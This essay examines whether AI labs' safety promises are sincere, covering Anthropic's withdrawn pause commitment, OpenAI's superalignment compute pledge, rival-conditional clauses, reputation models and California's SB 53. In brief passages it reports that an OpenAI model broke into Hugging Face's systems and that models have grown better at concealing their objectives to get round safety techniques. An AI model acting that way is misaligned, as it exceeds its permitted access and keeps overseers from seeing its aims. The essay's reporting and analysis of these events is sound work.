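Anthropic may have been a feigned cooperator, which wanted a reputation for restraint and never meant to pause. The best evidence for this is Karnofsky's defence of the change. He does not believe that any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one, however it is worded. If Anthropic's leaders were convinced of this in 2023, they could not sincerely have promised to pause, because people cannot intend to do what they are sure they will not even try to do. But Karnofsky joined the company full-time only in January 2025, and his beliefs in 2026 are weak evidence of what its leaders intended in 2023.

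Anthropic did keep some burdensome parts of the policy. In May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards, including filters that sometimes block legitimate customers, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. Anthropic also admitted, in a list of shortcomings from 2024, that it finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others.

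A feigned cooperator would do these things too, as long as it valued its reputation more than avoiding the burden. Anthropic says the burden of implementing the level 3 safeguards on its operations was reasonable, so they were not a very severe test of its sincerity.

The timing counts more strongly against feigning. A company feigning cooperation would do best to leave the promise in place, benefit from the reputation, and drop the promise only when it had to pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise before then and accepted the criticism. Karnofsky considered preparing a new policy and holding it back until the company needed to escape the old one, but decided against it. However, he complains about the daily burden of the old rules, so the company gained something by dropping them early.

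Another reading is that Anthropic was sincere but not resolute. Like myopic Bill, it meant to do its part but reconsidered its remaining options as the work came closer. Karnofsky's account of the higher safety levels fits this reading well, since he asks whether a long pause would be a good idea for Anthropic now. A resolute agent would ask whether it had learned something that would have stopped it from making the promise. In 2023 Anthropic had already written that compliance might require research breakthroughs, and it had committed to pause if they did not come.

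Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. The following month, Anthropic reissued the policy with the commitment still in its opening lines. This does not prove insincerity, because he was one employee and the company had not yet decided. But it does show a difficulty with promises by organisations, because a company can abandon a plan after hiring people who never agreed with it, whereas a person has to change his own mind.

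### Whether the condition was there from the start

On a third reading, Anthropic resembled a constrained maximizer in that it promised to hold back only if its rivals did. Karnofsky says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. This is true of version 2.1, but in the first version it is true only of the emergency exception, which concerned an imminent catastrophe caused by someone like a rogue state. The first version's footnote about rivals supported the opposite reading, and Anthropic now says its earlier commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

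Anthropic may have had an unstated condition in mind. In 2026 it explained that it had always expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. But an unstated hope does not limit a promise. In Hume's story, the farmer makes his promise to the neighbour whose help he wants, so the neighbour's failure to help would release him. Anthropic made its promise to the public, so a rival's recklessness does not release it unless it stated that condition when it made the promise.

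The third reading better describes Anthropic since 2026. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if other companies do not, but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does.

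A conditional cooperator would want such laws because they would assure it that the others were holding back too. But a straightforward maximizer might also call for them if it expected them to fail, or to hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Measures Anthropic adopts before any law requires them are better evidence of its motives.

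### Whether new information justified the change

On the last reading, Anthropic was sincere and was right to revise its promise when it learned more. In 2023, government interest in AI safety was near its height, and Anthropic could reasonably have expected more regulation than it got. But Karnofsky says that the shortfall in regulation had been clear for some time by 2026 and did not prompt the revision. He presents the change mainly as the correction of a design flaw, and thinks that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. If he is right, the promise was a mistake from the beginning, and Anthropic did not need new information to see that.

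The unclear test results are new information too, but they did not make the promise harder to keep. They made it harder to convince other people of the danger. Version 2.1 already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise, and the company did so in 2025. Whether the unclear results justify the revision depends on the pause's purpose. A pause would still have helped prevent Anthropic's own models from causing a catastrophe, but Anthropic had reason to doubt that stopping alone would reduce the danger from everyone's models.

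The 2023 text supports the narrower purpose, because in it Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. A charitable account is that its leaders meant what they wrote, hoped that governments would act before the promise became a serious burden, and reconsidered when this did not happen. On this account, they were sincere, and they reconsidered partly because of new information but more because of irresolution. This fits the documents better than deliberate feigning does, but the documents are weak evidence of what anyone privately intended.

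Internal records from 2023 could show which reading is correct. If Anthropic was sincere, there should be plans for how the company would pay its staff and suppliers during a pause, as the first version promised. Emails in which executives assured one another that they would never have to pause would point to feigning. An early draft with an escape clause for ordinary rivals would support the conditional reading, but it would also raise the question of why Anthropic left the clause out.

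Anthropic's finances offer some evidence of whether it was preparing to pause. The governance commitments in version 2.1 include procedures for pausing training, but no longer include a promise to keep enough money for a pause. According to Mowshowitz, by October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments could make a long pause very difficult, depending on when the payments are due and whether Anthropic can cancel them. If Anthropic signed many of the contracts while the old promise was in force, that would suggest it was not preparing to keep the promise.

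Anthropic's conduct under the new policy may be more revealing. It now expects to have the kind of model the appendix covers. If it finds itself clearly ahead and slows down until it can show the risk is contained, it will have kept a promise that put it at a real disadvantage. But Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence of its lead is clear. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes using AI to speed up AI research as essential to keeping up with its rivals.

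## OpenAI's compute pledge and promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy was fairly clear about what would breach it. The company would be in breach if it went on training more powerful models without the safeguards it had promised. Two months earlier, its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had made a promise that was much harder to check. It pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The team it set up for this research lasted ten months, and OpenAI later said it had never meant the pledge for that team alone.

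### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team looking for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, even when those systems are much smarter than humans. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips.

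The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, which would soon be a small part of its total if the company kept growing. Readers could easily miss this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as though it includes later purchases. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

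OpenAI also left the schedule open. A source quoted in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. As a hypothetical example of how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled its capacity every year after that.

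| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then the rest | 2 | 20 | 1.3% |

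The most generous reading of the pledge requires fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could deliver very little for three years and then fulfill the pledge with about six days' worth of its total compute.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team's total compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team published experiments on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

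Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

The low total does not by itself prove a breach. Ten months into a four-year pledge, a team would have received only about 4% of the 2023 amount on the even schedule and less than 2% on the back-loaded one. The refusals are stronger evidence, because if OpenAI had meant to deliver the compute later, it could have told the people leading the research when to expect it.

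Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortages began, which matters for judging whether OpenAI was ever sincere. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. On this account, OpenAI may have meant its promise but stopped honouring it once Sutskever lost his influence. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the start, which fits better with a promise that the people controlling the budget never planned to keep, though carelessness could also explain it.

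Apart from Leike's posts, most of what outsiders know about the compute pledge comes from insiders who spoke anonymously. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, and agreements like these make it harder for outsiders to judge a company's intentions. Altman said he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

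### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future ones.

That summer, US senators asked in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024) whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. OpenAI answered that it would. It said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured, over several years, and had always intended this for safety work across the company. Altman repeated the commitment on social media but left out the limit to compute already secured. NDTV then reported the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

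The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said the team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. By 2024 the purpose had widened to AI safety in general, so OpenAI could count work toward the pledge that it had originally kept separate.

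In 2026, OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its models, which made it clearer how much the wider version could cover. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That figure is unrelated to the pledge, and monitoring today's models is not research on controlling superhuman ones, but a company free to count any safety work could include it.

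### What a vague promise is worth

Suppose Bill wants Rose's help with his harvest and promises her a fifth of his labour over the next four years. She helps him at once. He works for an hour in her field the first summer, and when she complains, he tells her that the four years are not over, that he meant a fifth of the hours he had free on the day he promised, and that mending their shared fence counts. Rose cannot show that he has broken his word.

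Someone who feigns cooperation usually risks exposure when the time comes to keep the promise. If the terms are loose enough, it never becomes obvious to everyone that he has broken it. Defectors on the game show in *Malleable Lies* seemed to prefer loosely worded promises. OpenAI's promise, whatever its intent, is more deceptive in form than theirs because its percentage and deadline make it look exact.

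The pledge's loose terms do not prove bad faith. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to change substantially, and a team that does not yet know what experiments it will run can hardly ask for a fixed number of chips each quarter. Read literally, the four-year pledge also gives OpenAI until July 2027, though compute delivered in the last few months would do little for research meant to succeed by then. OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it, apparently including the people it had hired to do the work. It is much less certain that OpenAI planned to break it from the beginning.

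OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing an amount, a schedule and the name of the team. It could also have stated any exception it wanted, for example by promising the chips unless revenue fell below some level. Rose can decide what such a promise is worth before she helps.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI did state an exception to some of its other promises. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers AI that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

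The exception applies if another developer, in the words of OpenAI's announcement, "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then require less of itself in the same area of risk. The framework says that it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and sets three further conditions:

- Lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
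- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause is still a better promise than the compute pledge, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the exception and outsiders can ask for the evidence. But no independent body has to agree that the rival's safeguards are inadequate, and OpenAI does not promise to restore its own if the rival's improve. Comparing the rival's safeguards with OpenAI's may also be difficult. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse have to provide.

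Rivals can also affect OpenAI's judgement of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because its safety advisers consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this judgement.

OpenAI had to act on its promise about Critical models in August 2026, when it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and suspended many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI confirmed the classification that September in *Path to Astra* (2026). These pauses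 are evidence that OpenAI will accept a real burden to keep a promise with a recognisable trigger, though outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of how much it stopped.

The 2025 framework was then due for replacement. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on complying with new laws. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but was still rewriting it in August. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

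### Other labs and the Seoul commitments

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser exception than OpenAI's. The company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, and it did not include OpenAI's three conditions.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. A model does not uniquely enable an attack if an equally capable one is already available, so a rival's careless release could mean that the commitment no longer covers Meta's model. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons by comparing a model's help with that of tools available in 2021.

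A shared promise helped prompt most of these documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had frameworks by the end of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in February 2025, some only days before the deadline. xAI produced a draft, promised a finished version within three months, and took about six. Nvidia published at around the same time, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty. The other eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

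In this case, outsiders could easily check whether each company had published a framework by the deadline. The quality of a framework was harder to judge, and a company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little.

### Whether a stated condition helps

A lab with a release clause is at least being honest. If its leaders are convinced that they would never hold back while a reckless competitor overtook them, they cannot sincerely promise to hold back in that case, any more than Bill can intend to drink the toxin. But they can sincerely promise to hold back as long as others do. Governments and customers then know what they can rely on, and that they need other protection against the reckless competitor.

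The clause may also discourage recklessness. In the cap trade, a player gains by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, but not against someone who can foresee the defection and defect too. A lab would have less to gain from loosening its safeguards first if it expected its rivals to loosen theirs as soon as it did.

This is a good argument about competition between labs, but it leaves out everybody else. Rose protects herself and harms no third party when she keeps her cap because she expects Bill to keep his. When a lab lowers its safeguards because a rival has, it protects its market position but exposes the public to two poorly guarded systems instead of one. OpenAI's first condition is supposed to prevent this, but if six labs with the same clause act one after another, and each adds 5% to the existing risk because it thinks that isn't a meaningful increase, the risk rises by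 34%.

Promises that depend on rivals can also fail because a lab wrongly concludes that a rival has defected. Suppose five labs are all keeping their promises, and each watches the other four. If each lab has a 2% chance per year of making this mistake about any given rival, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 33%. The mistaken lab lowers its safeguards, which gives the others a real defection to respond to. A stricter standard of proof that cuts the chance of each error to 0.5% would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 10%, but labs would also miss more genuine defections.

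The first defector need not have promised anything, because OpenAI's exception covers any developer of advanced AI, including the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline and those that never signed. If every lab had such an exception, the least careful developer in the world could release all the others from their promises, though OpenAI's third condition would still require them to stay somewhat safer than that developer.

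A release clause is therefore worth having when the alternative is a hidden intention to defect. It does less damage if the trigger is narrow, an outsider confirms that it has been met, and the lab has to restore its safeguards afterwards. OpenAI's clause has a fairly narrow trigger but lacks the other two features.

Common rules could make such clauses less necessary. In September 2026 Altman said that the industry should put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed shared standards that would require labs to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each of a series of thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence a lab would need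 to pass it, as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out. Until someone settles both, all the labs could sign up and still disagree about whether any of them had broken the agreement.

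## Does a lab gain by a safety reputation while keeping the option to defect?

If nobody has the authority to rule that a lab has broken a promise, the lab's main selfish reason for keeping it is its reputation. People may prefer to work for or buy from a company they trust, and governments may be more willing to leave it alone. A lab could enjoy these benefits for years and still defect once it had enough to gain.

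### How much temptation a reputation outweighs

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth v a year to a lab, and the lab values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now. It gets a chance to break a promise and gain D. If it does so, others find out with probability d, and from next year the reputation is gone for good. The reputation at stake is worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

The lab loses this only if others find out, so a self-interested lab keeps its promise as long as

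D ≤ dδv/(1 − δ).

Let v be 1, so that D is measured in years' worth of reputation. If d is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the reputation outweighs any temptation up to 4.5. If δ is only 0.5, the limit falls to 0.5, and the lab would defect for anything worth more than six months of its reputation. The limits are the same if the temptation returns every year until somebody notices the defection.

For a company, δ reflects both impatience and the chance that its reputation will still matter next year. Suppose a lab thinks the race to build the most capable AI could soon end with one company so far ahead that it no longer needs anybody's trust. The table shows how this belief affects a lab that would otherwise value next year at 0.95 of this one, with d still at 0.5.

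| Chance each year that the race ends | δ | Largest temptation the reputation outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.5 |

A decisive prize also raises D, because cutting a corner now might determine who wins it. So a lab that expects such a prize soon has more to gain by defecting and less to lose, and its reputation restrains it less than it would a washing machine maker. The belief that very powerful AI is near gives a lab a reason to make safety promises but weakens its selfish reason to keep them.

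### Opportunists who imitate a sincere partner

If everyone knows when the dealings will end, reputation should not sustain cooperation. Suppose Bill and Rose will trade caps exactly fifty times. Bill has no selfish reason to cooperate in the last round. They both know he will defect then, so nothing he does in round 49 can affect round 50. He therefore has no selfish reason to cooperate in round 49 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate in games like this.

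*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about whether a player is an opportunist is enough to explain cooperation. If Rose thinks there is even a slight chance that Bill always returns cooperation, an opportunistic Bill does best to act that way until near the end. In the model, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the strength of the doubt, but not on the length of the series.

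A simplified cap trade illustrates this, using figures that are not from their paper. Every week for fifty weeks, Bill meets a new trader who knows how he treated all the earlier ones. She has to decide first whether to hand over her cap, which is worthwhile for her only if Bill is at least 50% likely to hand over his. The traders initially see a 1% chance that Bill is sincere.

In the last week an opportunist will keep his cap, so the trader deals with Bill only if she is at least 50% sure that he is sincere. A week earlier she needs to be only 25% sure, because an opportunist who wants the last trader's cap will sometimes cooperate too. This threshold halves with each earlier week, and with seven weeks to go it is below 1%. The traders therefore trust Bill from the start. Even if he is an opportunist, he always cooperates for the first 43 weeks and may cheat in any of the last seven. If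 the traders had initially given him a 10% chance of being sincere, he would have cooperated until the last four weeks.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested the theory by varying whether players could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The players' behaviour strongly supported the theory's prediction.

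An opportunistic lab could follow Bill's example as long as some people think it might be sincere. Unlike the traders, though, the public can't count the weeks until the end. A lab sees its own unreleased models before anyone else, so it may be the first to know that the end is close, and others may trust it for longer than they should.

### What a kept promise reveals

The traders learn nothing about Bill's sincerity from his first 43 weeks of good conduct. Most evidence is between useless and conclusive, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. The updated odds that a lab is sincere are the prior odds multiplied by the chance that a sincere lab would have acted as it did, divided by the chance that an opportunist would have.

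Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. The lab then makes ten promises that are easy to keep, and keeps them all. A sincere lab keeps such a promise 99% of the time and an opportunist 95% of the time, since breaking one would gain it little. The chance of keeping all ten is about 90% for the sincere lab and 60% for the opportunist. The odds that the lab is sincere therefore rise from even to about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of about 60%.

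Now suppose the lab makes just one promise, which turns out to be hard to keep. A sincere lab keeps it 90% of the time and an opportunist 20%. If the lab keeps it, the odds that the lab is sincere rise to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. The lab would have to keep 37 easy promises to raise the probability as much.

An observer learns more about a lab when it breaks an easy promise than when it keeps one. If an opportunistic lab breaks such promises 5% of the time and a sincere lab 1%, a single breach lowers the probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to about 17%. Missing one easy deadline therefore reveals more about a lab than meeting ten, unless the lab has a good excuse.

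Most of the promises that labs have visibly kept, such as publishing a safety framework, were fairly easy to keep. Seeing a lab keep a promise despite a strong reason to break it would be more informative.

### What a safety reputation brings in

v is hard to measure because companies known for safety are also known for other things. There is some testimony about its effect on hiring. Readers who objected when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment said that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Leike left OpenAI complaining that safety had come second to products. So a reputation for safety probably helps a lab recruit and keep people who care about safety, though they may be a small part of the workforce.

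The evidence on customers is harder to interpret. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Particle News, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was roughly $14 billion that month and $47 billion when it submitted a confidential draft prospectus. Customers evidently did not abandon it over the broken promise. But in the week of the withdrawal, Anthropic also refused a demand from the US military in order to keep a different promise. Some customers may have admired that, so the revenue figures don't show how they reacted to the withdrawal alone.

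Product quality seems to matter more to buyers than either. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers slow by its standards. He attributes this mainly to a period when its models compared less well in usefulness with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, v is small compared with what a lab can earn by having the best model, which is also what it would gain by cutting corners.

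Governments do trust labs to some extent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a California law that relies on AI companies to design their own safety practices and has public bodies check them. But the law extends this trust to every large lab. If one lab behaves badly, all of them may face stricter rules, so that lab bears only part of the damage. The benefit of good behaviour is also shared with rivals. The selfish case for behaving well is therefore weaker than it would be if each company had only its own reputation to protect.

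### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic's reputation for keeping to its limits became a liability with one part of the American government. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. They later fell out over how the department could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

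Anthropic refused to give way. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and that the government had never publicly applied this label to an American company.

The direct loss would have been only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, even if the whole $200 million had been due in one year. The label threatened a much larger loss, because it could have driven away every customer that also worked for the military. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The company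 was less reassuring to investors. In the prospectus for its share sale, it warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had sufficient grounds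 to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

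The government's argument oddly echoes Gauthier's. According to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*, the government told the court that AI models are opaque and change quickly, and that trust between the two sides had broken down. Gauthier's cooperators do better because their partners can tell that they will keep their commitments. Here the government could tell that the lab would keep its commitment, but did not like the commitment. A lab's reputation is worth different amounts to different audiences, and a firm limit that attracts one customer may put off another.

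Anthropic's refusal is real evidence of its sincerity. Keeping this promise required a much larger sacrifice than publishing a report, but the whole country was watching, so Anthropic could hardly have given in unnoticed. With d at 1 and δ at 0.9, the limit in the model doubles from 4.5 to 9, and a purely self-interested lab might also have held out. Suppose a sincere lab would have refused 90% of the time and an opportunist, with its public image at stake, 50%. The refusal then raises an observer's probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to about 64%. This evidence bears mostly on what Anthropic does in public, and less on what it would do in a training run that no outsider can see.

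The dispute may also change what other labs do. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, other labs will know that keeping to a stated limit could be expensive, and may choose not to state one.

### How a breach comes to light

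For promises about what happens inside a lab, d depends mostly on insiders. Half a dozen of them, speaking anonymously, revealed the shortfall in OpenAI's compute pledge. Outside evaluators such as METR have seen some of Anthropic's internal data, though the company decides how much of it the public can read. If insiders, evaluators and regulators each had a 20% chance of catching a breach, d would be about 49% if those chances were independent. In practice it would be lower, because evaluators see what the lab shows them and regulators rely largely on the lab's own reports.

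Few people have the expertise to check a lab's claims, and the labs hire some of them. *Trust but Verify* has an author who now works at Anthropic and an adviser who is at OpenAI. They may do useful work there, but they can no longer independently judge their employers.

The model assumes that others discover a defection within a year. If they take three years, the limit falls from 4.5 to about 3.6 for a patient lab (δ = 0.9) and from 0.5 to about 0.13 for a less patient one (δ = 0.5). Slow detection therefore lowers the limit by a larger proportion for less patient labs, which reputation already restrains less.

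Labs may also be finding it harder to detect their own breaches. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose visibility into its operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions may decline. A lab in this position could break a safety promise without anyone there deciding to, and if no one there knew about the breach, no one could leak it.

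### California's law on safety statements

A law can add a penalty to the loss of reputation. If a lab that others catch also has to pay a fine F, it keeps its promise as long as

D ≤ d[δv/(1 − δ) + F].

The fine F does not shrink when the lab expects the race to end soon, provided the lab has to pay it before then. Fines are therefore especially useful against labs that have stopped caring about their reputations.

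California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American attempt to hold AI developers to their safety commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with their frameworks. Good faith is a defence if the statement was reasonable at the time.

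As passed, the law caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The fine can hardly deter a company of this size, so the law has to work mainly by raising d. An official finding that a lab lied about safety would be much harder to dismiss than an anonymous quotation in a magazine.

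The law also punishes lying about a plan more than changing it. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law would catch a lab that secretly ignored its own policy, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from openly withdrawing its pause commitment. It may even encourage vagueness, since a lab that has promised little runs little risk of making a false statement about its compliance.

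SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, which could also raise d. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) found that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The protections mainly cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices that the safety team never gets its chips might well fall outside them. Winshell's earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened other parts of the bill and that its sponsors had traded away safety and liability provisions.

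Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to one of the first serious incidents, a break-in by OpenAI's AI. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

SB 53 remains in force and is still the only California law that places safety duties on the labs themselves, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A newer law creates state-credentialed auditors but does not require any lab to use them, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification and on placing auditors inside the labs. The state released its next steps on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's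 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All of these laws are vulnerable to federal challenge, and the Justice Department has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws.

Securities law could matter more than any of these. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and investors can now sue it over materially false statements in its prospectus. They bought about $81 billion of shares in the offering, so F could be very large. But such a suit compensates investors for their losses, so it would do little about a breach that endangered the public but raised the share price.

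### What a disposition is in a company

All of this treats a lab as a single agent with one set of aims. When Rose judges Bill, she can assume that the man who makes a promise in the spring will also decide whether to keep it in the autumn. A lab may have different leaders or owners by then.

A company's disposition must lie in something that outlasts particular decisions. Part of it lies in influential people. If OpenAI's compute pledge depended on Sutskever's influence, it was to some extent his commitment and not the company's. Another part lies in routines, such as a rule against starting a large training run before the safety tests are finished. Staff may follow such a rule out of habit, without asking each time whether it serves the company's interests. This is about as close as an organisation comes to McClennen's resolute agent.

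A lab's sincere promise may not survive a change of leadership. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that control of the lab passes to people who do not share its founders' commitments. The chance that this has not happened after five years is about 44%. Even an observer who was certain of the founders' sincerity should therefore give the promise less than even odds of lasting five years, unless something binds their successors. Companies have an advantage over individuals in that they can write down who holds power and on what terms, and outsiders can read it.

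### Whether boards, charters or laws can bind a lab

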